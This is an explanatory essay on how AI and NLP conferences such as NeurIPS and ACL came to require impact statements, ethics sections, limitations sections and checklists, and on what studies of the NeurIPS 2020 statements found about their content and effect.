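# Impact statements and ethics sections at AI and NLP conferences, and their effect on how papers report societal considerations

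## What conferences ask of authors, and how an effect could be shown

Impact statements and ethics sections are passages in which researchers discuss how their work might affect people and society. Since 2020, the main conferences in artificial intelligence (AI) and natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) have asked authors for some form of this discussion. Some ask for free text, others for a checklist or a compulsory section on limitations, and several also appoint people to review papers for ethical problems. It is easy to check whether authors comply with these rules but much harder to establish whether the rules have changed any research.

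### How a conference paper gets published

In AI, a conference paper is the finished publication, whereas most sciences publish finished work in journals and use conferences to discuss it. The largest general venues are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NLP has its own conferences, including ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which share a submission and review system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR).

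The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook describes a fairly typical procedure. Authors upload a single anonymised PDF by a fixed deadline. The main text may fill nine pages, not counting references, appendices and a compulsory checklist. Organisers can reject a paper without review if it breaks the formatting rules (desk rejection). Otherwise a handful of reviewers, most of them researchers in the same field, assess it under the supervision of an area chair. Authors then see the reviews and may answer each in up to 10,000 characters, but they may not upload a revised paper. Reviewers can change their minds, the chairs decide, and authors prepare final versions of accepted papers. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page gives 24 September for the decisions and 6 to 12 December for the main meeting in Sydney. Authors often revise rejected papers and submit them to the next conference.

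This calendar leaves little opportunity to rethink the work. The experiments are finished before review begins, and papers are usually either accepted or rejected. A few venues are adding other options. FAccT (2026), the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, will let reviewers send papers back for major or minor revision starting with its 2027 edition.

Conferences set the field's rules because researchers need publications to advance their careers, and Quartz described conferences in 2020 as the gatekeepers of AI publishing. Much of the research also comes from company laboratories, and the code is often free for anyone to use. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Quartz that there was "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life. Computing also lacks a professional body that can discipline its members, as medicine and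 law have, so conferences are among the few organizations in a position to regulate its ethics.

### What existing ethics boards leave out

Universities do have ethics committees, which in the United States are called institutional review boards (IRBs). IRBs grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. They exist to protect the people researchers experiment on. If a team pays crowdworkers to label abusive messages, a board may check that the workers consented and that the team keeps their data safe.

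US regulation explicitly excludes what happens after publication. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they weigh. A guidebook for board members, which LSU Law hosts online, gives examples of effects that boards should leave aside. Research on associative memory might help advertisers encourage harmful buying habits, and findings that link race or gender to intelligence might have profound effects on public policy.

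Most AI research never gets that far. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) built an alternative review at Stanford University, and their account of it, *ESR*, reports that Stanford's board does not regard a project about an algorithm, rather than about human behaviour, as research on human subjects. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of how people can misuse NLP research, likewise reports that boards look at projects with annotators or participants, and rarely at wider effects. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers but who are not its subjects. That would help a bystander more than somebody whom a product harms five years later.

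In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared how review boards and research funders consider the effects of research. Both do so early. Review boards consider good and bad effects, but only those of the research process itself. Funders also consider effects on society, but their wording steers applicants towards public benefit. As a result, neither routinely asked AI researchers about broader harms to society.

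### The 2018 proposal

In March 2018 twelve computing researchers proposed that peer reviewers should require authors to address the harms of their work as well as its benefits. They first published the proposal as a blog post of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society. The later archived version, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), begins by observing that authors advertise the good their work will do and leave out the harm. For example, a paper on automation mentions the tedious tasks it will abolish but not the people who earn a living from them. *It's Time to Do Something* compares this to a medical literature that reported the benefits of treatments and never the side effects.

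The proposed remedy was for reviewers to require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support what they said about impacts with prior research or reputable journalism, as they would any other claim. Reviewers would at first interpret "reasonable" leniently. One suggested threshold is that a paper should address any relevant harm that has received significant media attention.

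Under this proposal, reviewers could have rejected a paper for misrepresenting its consequences, but not because those consequences were bad. In the proposal's example, a study predicts illness from people's social media posts and discusses only the benefit of earlier diagnosis. Reviewers would reject it unless it also dealt with privacy, security and discrimination. Hecht and colleagues thought a conference should publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good, although they wanted universities and employers to count a habit of choosing such projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion. They wanted grant proposals judged more strictly. Reviewers should be very critical of any proposal whose net effect was likely to be negative, even after allowing for new policies or further research that might offset the damage, because taxpayers should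 not pay for research that hurts them.

An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) reported a combative discussion on the forum Hacker News, where one commenter wrote that engineers are not philosophers and lack the tools for the task. Hecht and colleagues argued that authors already make uncertain forecasts whenever they promise benefits. This seems right as a point about consistency, but it does not show that either sort of forecast is any good, and it does not apply to a theorist who promises society nothing. The proposal also could not settle a dispute of principle. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) later described a field split between people who want to keep facts apart from values and regard impact statements as an obstacle to fact-finding, and people who think the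 two are inseparable and see data scientists as stewards for society.

Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in standard wording. They discouraged it, but thought that even such text would improve on papers that never mentioned harm. That is a lower standard for success than their larger aim of changing what researchers build. Hecht told Quartz two years later that someone who has to present work "over and over again" with its negative impacts in plain view will start to choose differently. There is no reason to expect a pasted sentence to have this effect, because it doesn't show the work's negative impacts.

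### Five instruments and their dates

Conferences have since used five instruments. An impact statement is a free-text passage on the research's possible consequences for society. NeurIPS made one compulsory in 2020 under the name "broader impact statement". An ethics section, the NLP counterpart, discusses ethical considerations raised by the work under its own heading, usually outside the page limit. It can cover how authors paid annotators or obtained data as well as later uses of the work, so in that respect its scope is wider than an impact statement's.

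A limitations section states what weakens or limits a paper's claims, for instance that the authors tested a system only on English. Limitations are primarily a scientific matter and only partly overlap with harms. Poor performance on a dialect, for example, limits a claim about accuracy and may also hurt the people who speak that dialect.

A checklist is a fixed list of questions on responsible research that authors answer when they submit, usually with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. One question on the NeurIPS list is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the justification is a single sentence that refers readers to an appendix. A checklist adds little work to an overloaded review system, which may be part of its appeal. Prunkl and colleagues put submissions to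 NeurIPS 2020 at more than 11,000 and described peer review as under strain.

Finally, in ethics review, people appointed to judge ethical concerns examine papers separately from the technical review. This normally begins when a reviewer attaches an ethics flag, which marks the submission as raising such a concern.

Most of the dates after 2020 come from three studies published in 2026. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) traces the NLP checklist to several forerunners, including the NeurIPS checklist. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of the rule on limitations, and *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) covers ethics review at the machine learning conferences.

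| Year | Venue | Rule or practice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NeurIPS | Impact statement compulsory; ethics advisers assess some flagged papers | Prunkl and colleagues |
| 2020 | EMNLP | Rejection possible on ethical grounds | Quartz |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | Checklist; written ethics guidelines | Jinnath and Zhao; Nishi and colleagues |
| 2021 | NAACL | Ethics review, with questions on privacy and potential harms | Jinnath and Zhao |
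| 2022 | EMNLP | Limitations section compulsory | Thaeprasit and colleagues |
| 2022 | ICLR | First year with ethics flags in the public reviews that the study collected | Nishi and colleagues |
| 2023 | ACL; ARR from December | Limitations section compulsory | Thaeprasit and colleagues |
| 2024 | ARR | Revised Responsible NLP checklist | Jinnath and Zhao |
| 2025 | EMNLP | Organisers publish the checklists of all accepted papers | Jinnath and Zhao |
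| 2026 | NeurIPS | Checklist compulsory, separate impact section optional; program chairs can reject on ethical grounds in extreme cases | NeurIPS |

NeurIPS no longer requires a free-text section, while the NLP conferences have added a compulsory section.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An instrument can succeed in four senses. Authors may include a statement (presence). They may write something specific to their work (content). They may name an adverse impact, meaning a harm that the research or its use could cause. Or they may change what they do, for example by removing a dataset, adding a safety test, holding back a model, or dropping a project.

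Making impact statements compulsory can increase the number of papers that include one without increasing the number that name a harm or lead authors to change their research. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers a year and has no rule on impact statements. In 100 of them the authors volunteer a statement; 80 of those statements are specific to the work, 60 name a harm, and in 10 cases the authors changed the research because of it. The organisers then make statements compulsory. The next year, 100 papers include the same kinds of statements as before, and the other 900 include only a stock sentence saying that the authors foresee no negative consequences. The share of papers with a statement rises from 10% to 100%, while the other three counts stay at 80, 60 and 10. The share of statements that name a harm falls from 60% to 6%, although no one has become less candid. Correct figures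 could therefore be used to report either a tenfold improvement or a collapse.

Authors who take the question seriously can also leave out the risks that concern the public. Prunkl and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in nanoscience rather than AI, in which a British research council asked grant applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future effects on society; most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they lacked guidance and felt out of their depth.

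Some outcomes are also harder to measure than others. Software can check whether a section is present by searching for its heading, but it makes mistakes. Of 136 papers that the software of Thaeprasit and colleagues marked as lacking a limitations section, inspection showed that 41 were software errors. Assessing content requires judgement, and readers can disagree. When members of the same team sorted passages into types of limitation, their agreement was 0.644 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For harms, a reader must also judge valence, meaning whether a passage presents a consequence as good or bad, because even a long and detailed statement may discuss only benefits.

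Changes in the research itself are the hardest to detect, because the paper is often the only evidence. Nishi and colleagues compared rejected ICLR submissions with later public versions of the same work. If authors had added a discussion of harms but left the relevant methods and procedures unchanged, the team coded the revision as mainly rhetorical. A new consent procedure or safety evaluation counted as a change in the research. Comparing two versions can show what changed but not why, and it misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. ICLR is also the only one of the three big machine learning conferences that releases all its submissions and reviews.

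A rhetorical change can still be useful. Narrower claims mislead fewer readers, and an author who has described a harm may choose a different project next time. But a study of statements would miss that second effect, which would appear years later in the author's choice of topic.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing papers from before and after these rules is a natural but weak test of their effect, because other changes in the same years could have produced the same result, a problem called confounding.

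Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are one such change. They altered what papers are about, and a researcher who studies a chatbot used by millions has more harms to discuss than one who improves a parser, whether or not a rule requires the discussion. They also altered how people write. A model can produce a fluent ethics paragraph in seconds, so longer statements do not necessarily reflect more thought. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before EMNLP 2022, the first conference with a compulsory limitations section. Comparing NLP papers from 2021 with those from 2024 therefore measures the effects of the rule and of large language models together.

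Public concern had been rising for longer. Researchers told Axios in 2018 that worry about AI and the 2016 US election had together made the issue urgent, and Hecht spoke of a "sea change" in how computer scientists saw their responsibility. In 2022 Greene and colleagues listed surveillance, deepfakes, biased language models and misinformation among the public's complaints. Such concern can lead researchers to discuss harms in their papers without prompting from a conference. Two years before NeurIPS required anything, Joseph Redmon, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, wrote in a computer vision paper that researchers have a duty to consider harm. He added the note after a member of the military told him enthusiastically that the algorithm could analyse drone footage. Public concern also helped bring about the conference rules, so the two were bound to increase together.

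A better design compares a conference that adopts a rule with one that does not, over the same years. Suppose the share of papers that name a harm rises from 6% to 15% at the first and from 5% to 12% at the second. The first rises by nine points and the second by seven, so the rule might explain the two-point difference. This assumes that both shares would have risen equally without the rule, which is doubtful because the same researchers submit to several venues and bring their habits and templates with them, and those who dislike a requirement can submit elsewhere.

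Random assignment would address most of these problems. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing, each approved by an institutional review board, and could in principle randomly vary the wording of a checklist question across submissions. This would mainly show how the wording affects what authors write rather than how they do their research, because they would have finished their experiments before seeing the question.

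## NeurIPS 2020: a compulsory statement in every paper

In February 2020 the NeurIPS organisers put a milder version of the 2018 proposal into practice. Their *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The rule applied to every submission, however abstract. Papers were due on 5 June, so authors had less than four months' notice, and many projects must already have been well under way.

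### What authors and reviewers had to do

The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit and could be very short. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) told authors that they had to include the section but could write that a discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application. The organisers supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." For other papers, they suggested ways to begin sentences about positive impacts, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed.

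The template file that authors used to format their papers was even more permissive. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that it let authors opt out if they believed the requirement did not apply to them, and that it did not mention theory. Yet the call for papers also asked anyone presenting an algorithm to illustrate how it might eventually lead to a machine learning application, and an author who had done so could hardly claim to foresee no application.

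NeurIPS gave little official advice on what to write. It referred authors to the 2018 proposal, two blog posts, and one published paper as an example. One of the blog posts, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford. In it, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues called their advice unofficial and hoped that practice in assessing impacts would gradually build the field's expertise in governing technology.

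Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers said whether the authors had adequately addressed the work's broader impact (yes, no or only partially). Separately, they said whether the submission raised ethical concerns, for example because it could reinforce unfair bias or was primarily intended to cause harm. If the area chair shared such a concern, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would examine the paper. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but they could reject one on ethical grounds however good the science was.

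These two questions could work against each other. In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, a blog post from the end of the year, Jessica Hullman (2020) considered an author who knows of a danger that reviewers would probably miss. If the author describes it candidly, a reviewer may raise an ethics flag, and the ethics reviewers may then recommend rejection. That would not break the promise about impact statements, but the statement would still have led to the recommendation, so the author would be slightly safer saying nothing.

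In practice the danger was small. Prunkl and colleagues report that ethics advisers received 13 papers with strong technical reviews and an ethics flag, and that the conference rejected four of them. But authors could not have known this in June, and the organisers had given them conflicting information. In February Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect anonymous review (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, 2020). Authors later learned that they had to submit the statements for review.

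### The dispute over the rule

Researchers disagreed about the rule as soon as it appeared. Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He thought that specialists in ethics or social impact should deal with these issues, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own impact instead. Joseph Redmon, who had put a note about harm in his computer vision paper two years earlier, replied that he had since given up the field because of its possible dangers. He added that almost no face recognition research would be published if people took its impact on society seriously.

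Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, told VentureBeat that leaving the matter to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that companies turn AI research into products so quickly that researchers should think about its uses while they are still doing the research. This is a good argument that researchers have a duty to reflect, but it does not show that they are competent to do so, which was also Grosse's worry. Raji herself said that her education had given her no real vocabulary for such questions.

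Predicting a paper's effects on society was the hardest part of writing the statement. Margarita Boyarskaya and colleagues, in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), called forecasting risks, failures and harms "by no means trivial". Prunkl and colleagues explain that this is especially difficult in machine learning because one technique may have many applications, each affecting society in ways that even social scientists who specialise in the subject struggle to predict. But the people who built a method are well placed to know its technical limits. For example, they may not know which companies will adopt a face recognition system, but they can test whether it makes more mistakes in poor light.

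Theorists had a stronger case for exemption, since a proof about how fast an algorithm converges has no direct use. The organisers let them opt out, which spared them from speculating but also meant that nobody had to examine the general methods that many later applications might depend on.

Some authors also complained about the time the statement took. In a survey from that year, one called it "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Raji thought people were "freaking out a little bit" over something that was not a big deal. The statement adds only a few paragraphs to months of work, but authors write it in the last days before a deadline. Prunkl and colleagues expected authors to spend those days on the paper itself if the statement had little effect on acceptance.

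Some readers of *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, supported the rule without expecting much from the statements. In the comments, David Kristoffersson welcomed the rule but warned that authors without guidance would "think of wildly different things". Gordon Seidoh Worley expected some papers to gain only "extra fluff sections" but still thought the rule a small win, because concern for safety would become more normal. Another commenter invoked Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being informative once people have a reason to aim at it. An impact statement might have indicated a thoughtful author while statements were voluntary, but it could no longer do so once every paper had to have one.

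The field also had no settled norms for judging a statement. SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, had faced a similar problem in 2015 over a study of internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites were accessible, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debates, the programme committee published the paper with a note at the top about its ethical problems. Prunkl and colleagues conclude from this that a committee's oversight is weaker when the community has not agreed on what is acceptable. Littman expected norms for impact statements to form over several conferences, but NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist after one year.

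### Predicted benefits and risks

Prunkl and colleagues predicted what the rule might do by looking at the record of ethics boards, research funders and other conferences. They expected benefits of four kinds:

- **Anticipation:** authors might notice a possible use or a technical danger early, which would give regulators more time to respond.
- **Action:** researchers could then work on a remedy or change direction, and governments and companies could change their plans.
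- **Reflection and awareness:** writing statements might get researchers used to thinking about consequences, and over the years some would choose different projects.
- **Coordination:** the statements as a whole would show which risks the field agreed on, and might bring in experts from other disciplines.

Some of these benefits would take much longer to appear than others. An author can reflect on a project in an afternoon, but training a generation of researchers to choose their projects differently would take many years, longer than the rule lasted.

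The list of risks was longer. Statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. They might trivialise ethics by suggesting that a computer scientist can work out the consequences of a technology in a paragraph. Prunkl and colleagues, who include philosophers and technical researchers, noted that it would seem odd to ask ethicists to append a statement on whether their concept of fairness is efficiently computable. Authors might come to resent the subject, and readers might feel falsely reassured by a statement that omitted the main danger. The rule might also imply that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is something to add at the end. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, had already dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. Finally,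 the research community might split along political or institutional lines.

Many of these risks arose because authors gained little by writing a good statement and might lose something by writing a frank one. Company researchers in particular had reason to play down risks that could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits. Prunkl and colleagues suggested prizes for good statements, help from outside experts, and encouragement for authors to cite one another's statements, since researchers care about citations. They also warned that authors would copy guidance that was too detailed and write poor statements if it was too thin.

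### What 1,898 statements contained

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statement from every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. Carolyn Ashurst had also worked on the unofficial guide for authors and on the predictions of the results. The team converted the papers to a searchable format, extracted the statements, and added each paper's subject area (supplied by the conference) and its authors' institutions and countries. They published the data for others to check. The data do not include statements from rejected papers.

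To count opt-outs, the team assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt. They read the other 361 statements and classified 185, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs. The shortest was "Not applicable". The team found 74 of the short statements hard to classify, and 45 of these are among the 185 opt-outs. In one, the authors said they expected no ethical aspects that were not "well understood by now". In another, they wrote that their method "brings risk", without elaborating. Counting none of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would have given a rate of about 7%, and counting all of them about 11%, so these decisions do not change the opt-out rate much. The 60-word threshold may matter more, because an 80-word explanation of why no statement was necessary would count as an attempt.

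Opt-outs varied greatly by subject, as these figures from Ashurst and colleagues show.

| Primary subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimization together made up 17% of the papers but, on these figures, more than two-fifths of the opt-outs. Three-quarters of the theorists still wrote something, although the organisers had told them they did not have to. Some may have had something to say, and others may have thought an empty section would look bad to reviewers, but the figures do not show how many had each motive.

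The mean statement was 169 words long, about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The organisers' example paper had a 191-word statement, so authors may have taken its length as a guide. Authors at companies were no more likely to opt out than others. They did so in 7% of papers written entirely in industry, compared with 9% of collaborations and 11% of papers written entirely at universities, although the industry figure represents only eight statements. These rates do not rule out the commercial pressure that Prunkl and colleagues feared, because a company's lawyers would presumably worry more about a detailed account of a product's dangers than about a bland paragraph.

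Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all had US affiliations, compared with 135 in papers with Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ, and that many researchers in China may find it harder to write in English. The statements came from a narrow range of places. About 65% of the papers had an author at a US institution and 13% had one at Google, while ten papers had an affiliation in South America and three had one in Africa. People in those regions may well experience harms that authors elsewhere do not think of.

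*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, an early large language model, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement discusses possible misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's 31 authors worked mainly on this analysis, and a list of contributions credits them by name for studying threats, fairness and ethical impacts. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

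The GPT-3 statement is the clearest example from 2020 of authors using the unlimited space for a serious study. It is also very unrepresentative, since few teams can assign several people to the subject. Statements in the 35 NLP papers average 340 words, but only 223 when GPT-3 is excluded. The statement's length does not show that the rule caused the analysis, because a company about to publish a system that could produce convincing text on demand had its own reasons to study misuse.

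Authors also disagreed about what they were supposed to discuss. Some wrote only about benefits, and some only about effects on their own technical field. Others considered only new effects, effects within the next six months, or whether other researchers could reproduce their results. Some went through the template's four prompts one by one. Kristoffersson was right that people would think of wildly different things, and how closely some authors followed the prompts suggests that the worry about copying was also justified.

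### Counting positive and negative words

The call had asked for both good and bad consequences. To see whether authors gave them equal attention, Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to list synonyms for "positive" and "negative". They then counted these words in each statement, excluding negated uses. Statements contained an average of 4.6 positive synonyms and 3.6 negative ones. About 90% had at least one positive synonym and 80% at least one negative one. Synonyms of "strength" were also more common than synonyms of "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6 per statement.

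This is a crude measure of valence, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge. A sentence can describe a benefit or a harm without using any synonym of "positive" or "negative", as in "this method could help doctors find tumours" or "police could use this system to follow protesters". Machine learning also uses both words as technical terms. A "false positive" is an error, and "negative examples" are examples that do not belong to a category.

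Another problem is that the sentences NeurIPS suggested in its official guidance contain the phrases "potential positive impact" and "negative consequences", so anyone who used them would add to both counts before saying anything about the research. The difference between 4.6 and 3.6 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the better evidence from people who read the statements.

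### What readers found in 300 statements

A team led by Priyanka Nanayakkara identified themes in a sample of 300 statements. Reading the statements this way, unlike counting words, allows a reader to recognise a harm that is described indirectly. The team examined how authors expressed consequences, including whether they presented them as positive or negative, how specific they were and how certain they sounded. It also examined which areas of life the consequences affected and what authors recommended to reduce the harm.

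According to Ashurst and colleagues, bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results) in 10%, and labour in 6%. These topics can come up as benefits as well as harms. For example, a faster algorithm may save electricity, and a new training method may reduce bias.

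The 2018 proposal had used people who lose their jobs to automation as a leading example of what authors leave out. Two years later, authors had to discuss negative outcomes, and most still did not mention work. At the 2019 conference, the organisers had suggested that authors might have to state the carbon footprint of their models, but they left this out of the 2020 rule. The more common topics were bias, robustness and privacy, which machine learning researchers already studied as technical problems. Authors seem to have chosen harms they knew how to write about, much as the nanoscientists in the earlier British experiment had written about laboratory safety.

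In the close reading, some authors also left out negative consequences, some stated that there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly. Hullman, who worked on this research with Nanayakkara, recalled in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that many statements were "fairly vacuous". They might name privacy or fairness but did not engage with existing research on either. Her remedy involves the related work section, which authors often write first. Authors who started early would have a better chance of noticing a problem while they could still adjust the work, though she doubted that this would make much difference in many cases.

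Ashurst and colleagues also point to encouraging trends that Boyarskaya and colleagues found in early versions of NeurIPS papers, and say that some authors investigated ethical issues thoroughly. The statements evidently varied so much that an average describes few of them well.

### How authors went about it

The text of a statement does not show how much thought went into it. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), of the Montreal company Element AI, asked authors directly. They distributed an anonymous survey through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Of the 50 respondents, 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

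A sample of this kind can show what sorts of reactions existed but not how common they were. People with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to answer. Even if the 37 respondents had been a random sample, a figure near 50% would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

A large majority of the submitters spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote the statement within their own group of co-authors, while the other six people took a different approach, such as asking for outside help. Almost half said that the task was not challenging, though several comments suggest that this was not because they understood their impacts well. One author admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

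More than three-quarters of the submitters believed the conference had not taken the statements into account, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Yet 43% felt confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault found this confidence surprising, but it makes sense if submitters thought almost any statement would qualify. Most of those who had spent less than an hour on theirs had their papers accepted, so submitters had little reason to think otherwise.

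The people who sought outside help had a lower rejection rate, but there were about six of them, so this is very weak evidence. The nanoscience experiment that Prunkl and colleagues describe is better evidence that such help is valuable. In that experiment, the applicants who dealt with the larger consequences of their work were the ones who had brought specialists from other disciplines into the project.

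Of the 50 respondents, 56% thought that "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement and 44% thought it was right. Postdocs and mid-career researchers liked this framing more than students and senior researchers did. Some supporters valued thinking about impact more than the written statement, and one said that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When asked what would have helped them, 92% chose examples of statements, but one respondent expected authors to look through previous years' papers for "inspiration" until the statements became a formality.

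### Which predictions came true

The prediction of poor quality has the most support in the data. Many authors wrote little, some ignored harms, and close readers found many of the statements empty. The prediction was partly an observation, because Prunkl and colleagues had already seen reviewers complain about the statements on social media. The evidence that the rule trivialised ethics is weaker. Ashurst and colleagues think the many very short statements could point that way, but a theorist who writes one honest sentence has not necessarily trivialised ethics. Showing that the rule had this effect would take evidence of how researchers' views of ethics changed, which a single survey after the event cannot provide.

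Some authors clearly resented the rule, but it is unknown whether most did. Author feedback was among the reasons the organisers gave for changing it in 2021. In the survey, academics and industry researchers were split over the framing in similar proportions, which gives no support to the fear that the community would divide along institutional lines, though the numbers are very small. Nobody tested whether the statements gave readers a false sense of security.

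The 90% of authors who did not opt out are weaker evidence of reflection than Ashurst and colleagues suggest, because the figure shows only that these authors wrote more than a refusal, and some may have done so quickly. The survey comments are better evidence that the rule made at least some people think. The statements also had modest success at coordination, since they showed that the field recognised bias and privacy as its problems and paid less attention to jobs. They did little to bring in other disciplines, judging by how few of the surveyed authors looked for help. Anticipation remains untested, because a test would require comparing the harms that authors named in 2020 with what people later did with the research.

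There is some evidence of action, mainly from the ethics review. The conference rejected four papers and accepted seven others on condition that their authors revise the impact statements or remove problematic datasets. Removing a dataset, unlike rewording a statement, changes the research itself. The authors made these changes because ethics reviewers had examined their work and acceptance depended on the result. Most authors who wrote impact statements had no ethics review and did not have to make changes to be accepted.

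## NeurIPS since 2021: a checklist and ethics reviewers

In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist. Drawing on the 2020 author survey and a workshop on broader impacts at that year's conference, they concluded in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it.

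### What replaced the statement

The checklist is part of the template file, so authors see it while they write. In 2021 it appeared after the references in the PDF that reviewers read. Its questions cover reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and societal impact. The chairs drew on NeurIPS's 2019 reproducibility checklist and NAACL's ethics questions. Volunteers tested the new checklist on their own papers.

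In 2021 authors could justify each answer briefly but did not have to. "Yes" was generally the better answer, but the chairs accepted that "no" was sometimes reasonable and did not treat it as grounds for rejection. They told reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. This addressed the problem Hullman had described, that a candid author does worse than a silent one, though reviewers may not always have followed the instruction.

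Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged, but did not require, authors to use the extra space for societal impacts. A paragraph about surveillance now took space that could have gone to another experiment, which probably mattered more to reviewers.

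NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines, because authors in 2020 had no public criteria to consult. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars drafted them. One member was Deborah Raji, who had defended the impact statement the year before. According to *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021), the first part covers effects on society, such as whether a method could injure living beings or seriously damage the environment. The second covers research practice, such as whether a dataset contains information that identifies people.

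### How the question on societal impact changed

In its 2021 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" In the 2026 version, it asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Authors were already answering the newer question in 2025.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
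| Impacts to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative | Positive and negative |
| Separate section | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Discussion counts towards page limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Justification of checklist answers | No question on impact | Optional | Compulsory |
| Checklist in the published paper | No question on impact | Encouraged | Compulsory |

The new wording makes the answers harder to interpret. A "no" can now mean that the paper discusses neither benefits nor harms, or only one of them, so even if the organisers published the share of "no" answers, it would not show how many papers leave out harms. NeurIPS still seems concerned about harms, since its 2026 handbook still tells authors to consider any potential negative impacts.

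The guidance under the question is much fuller than the 2020 advice. Authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when it is misused. If there is a direct path from the work to a harmful application, they should point it out. For example, a paper that improves image generators may reasonably mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. In its 2020 call, NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss such remote applications.

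Authors must now justify every answer in one or two sentences, even if the answer is "not applicable". If the checklist is missing, the organisers reject the paper without review. They generally do not reject a paper because an answer is "no", so the penalty ensures that authors include a checklist but has little effect on what they write in it.

### What authors answer

The following examples show kinds of answer and not how often authors give them.

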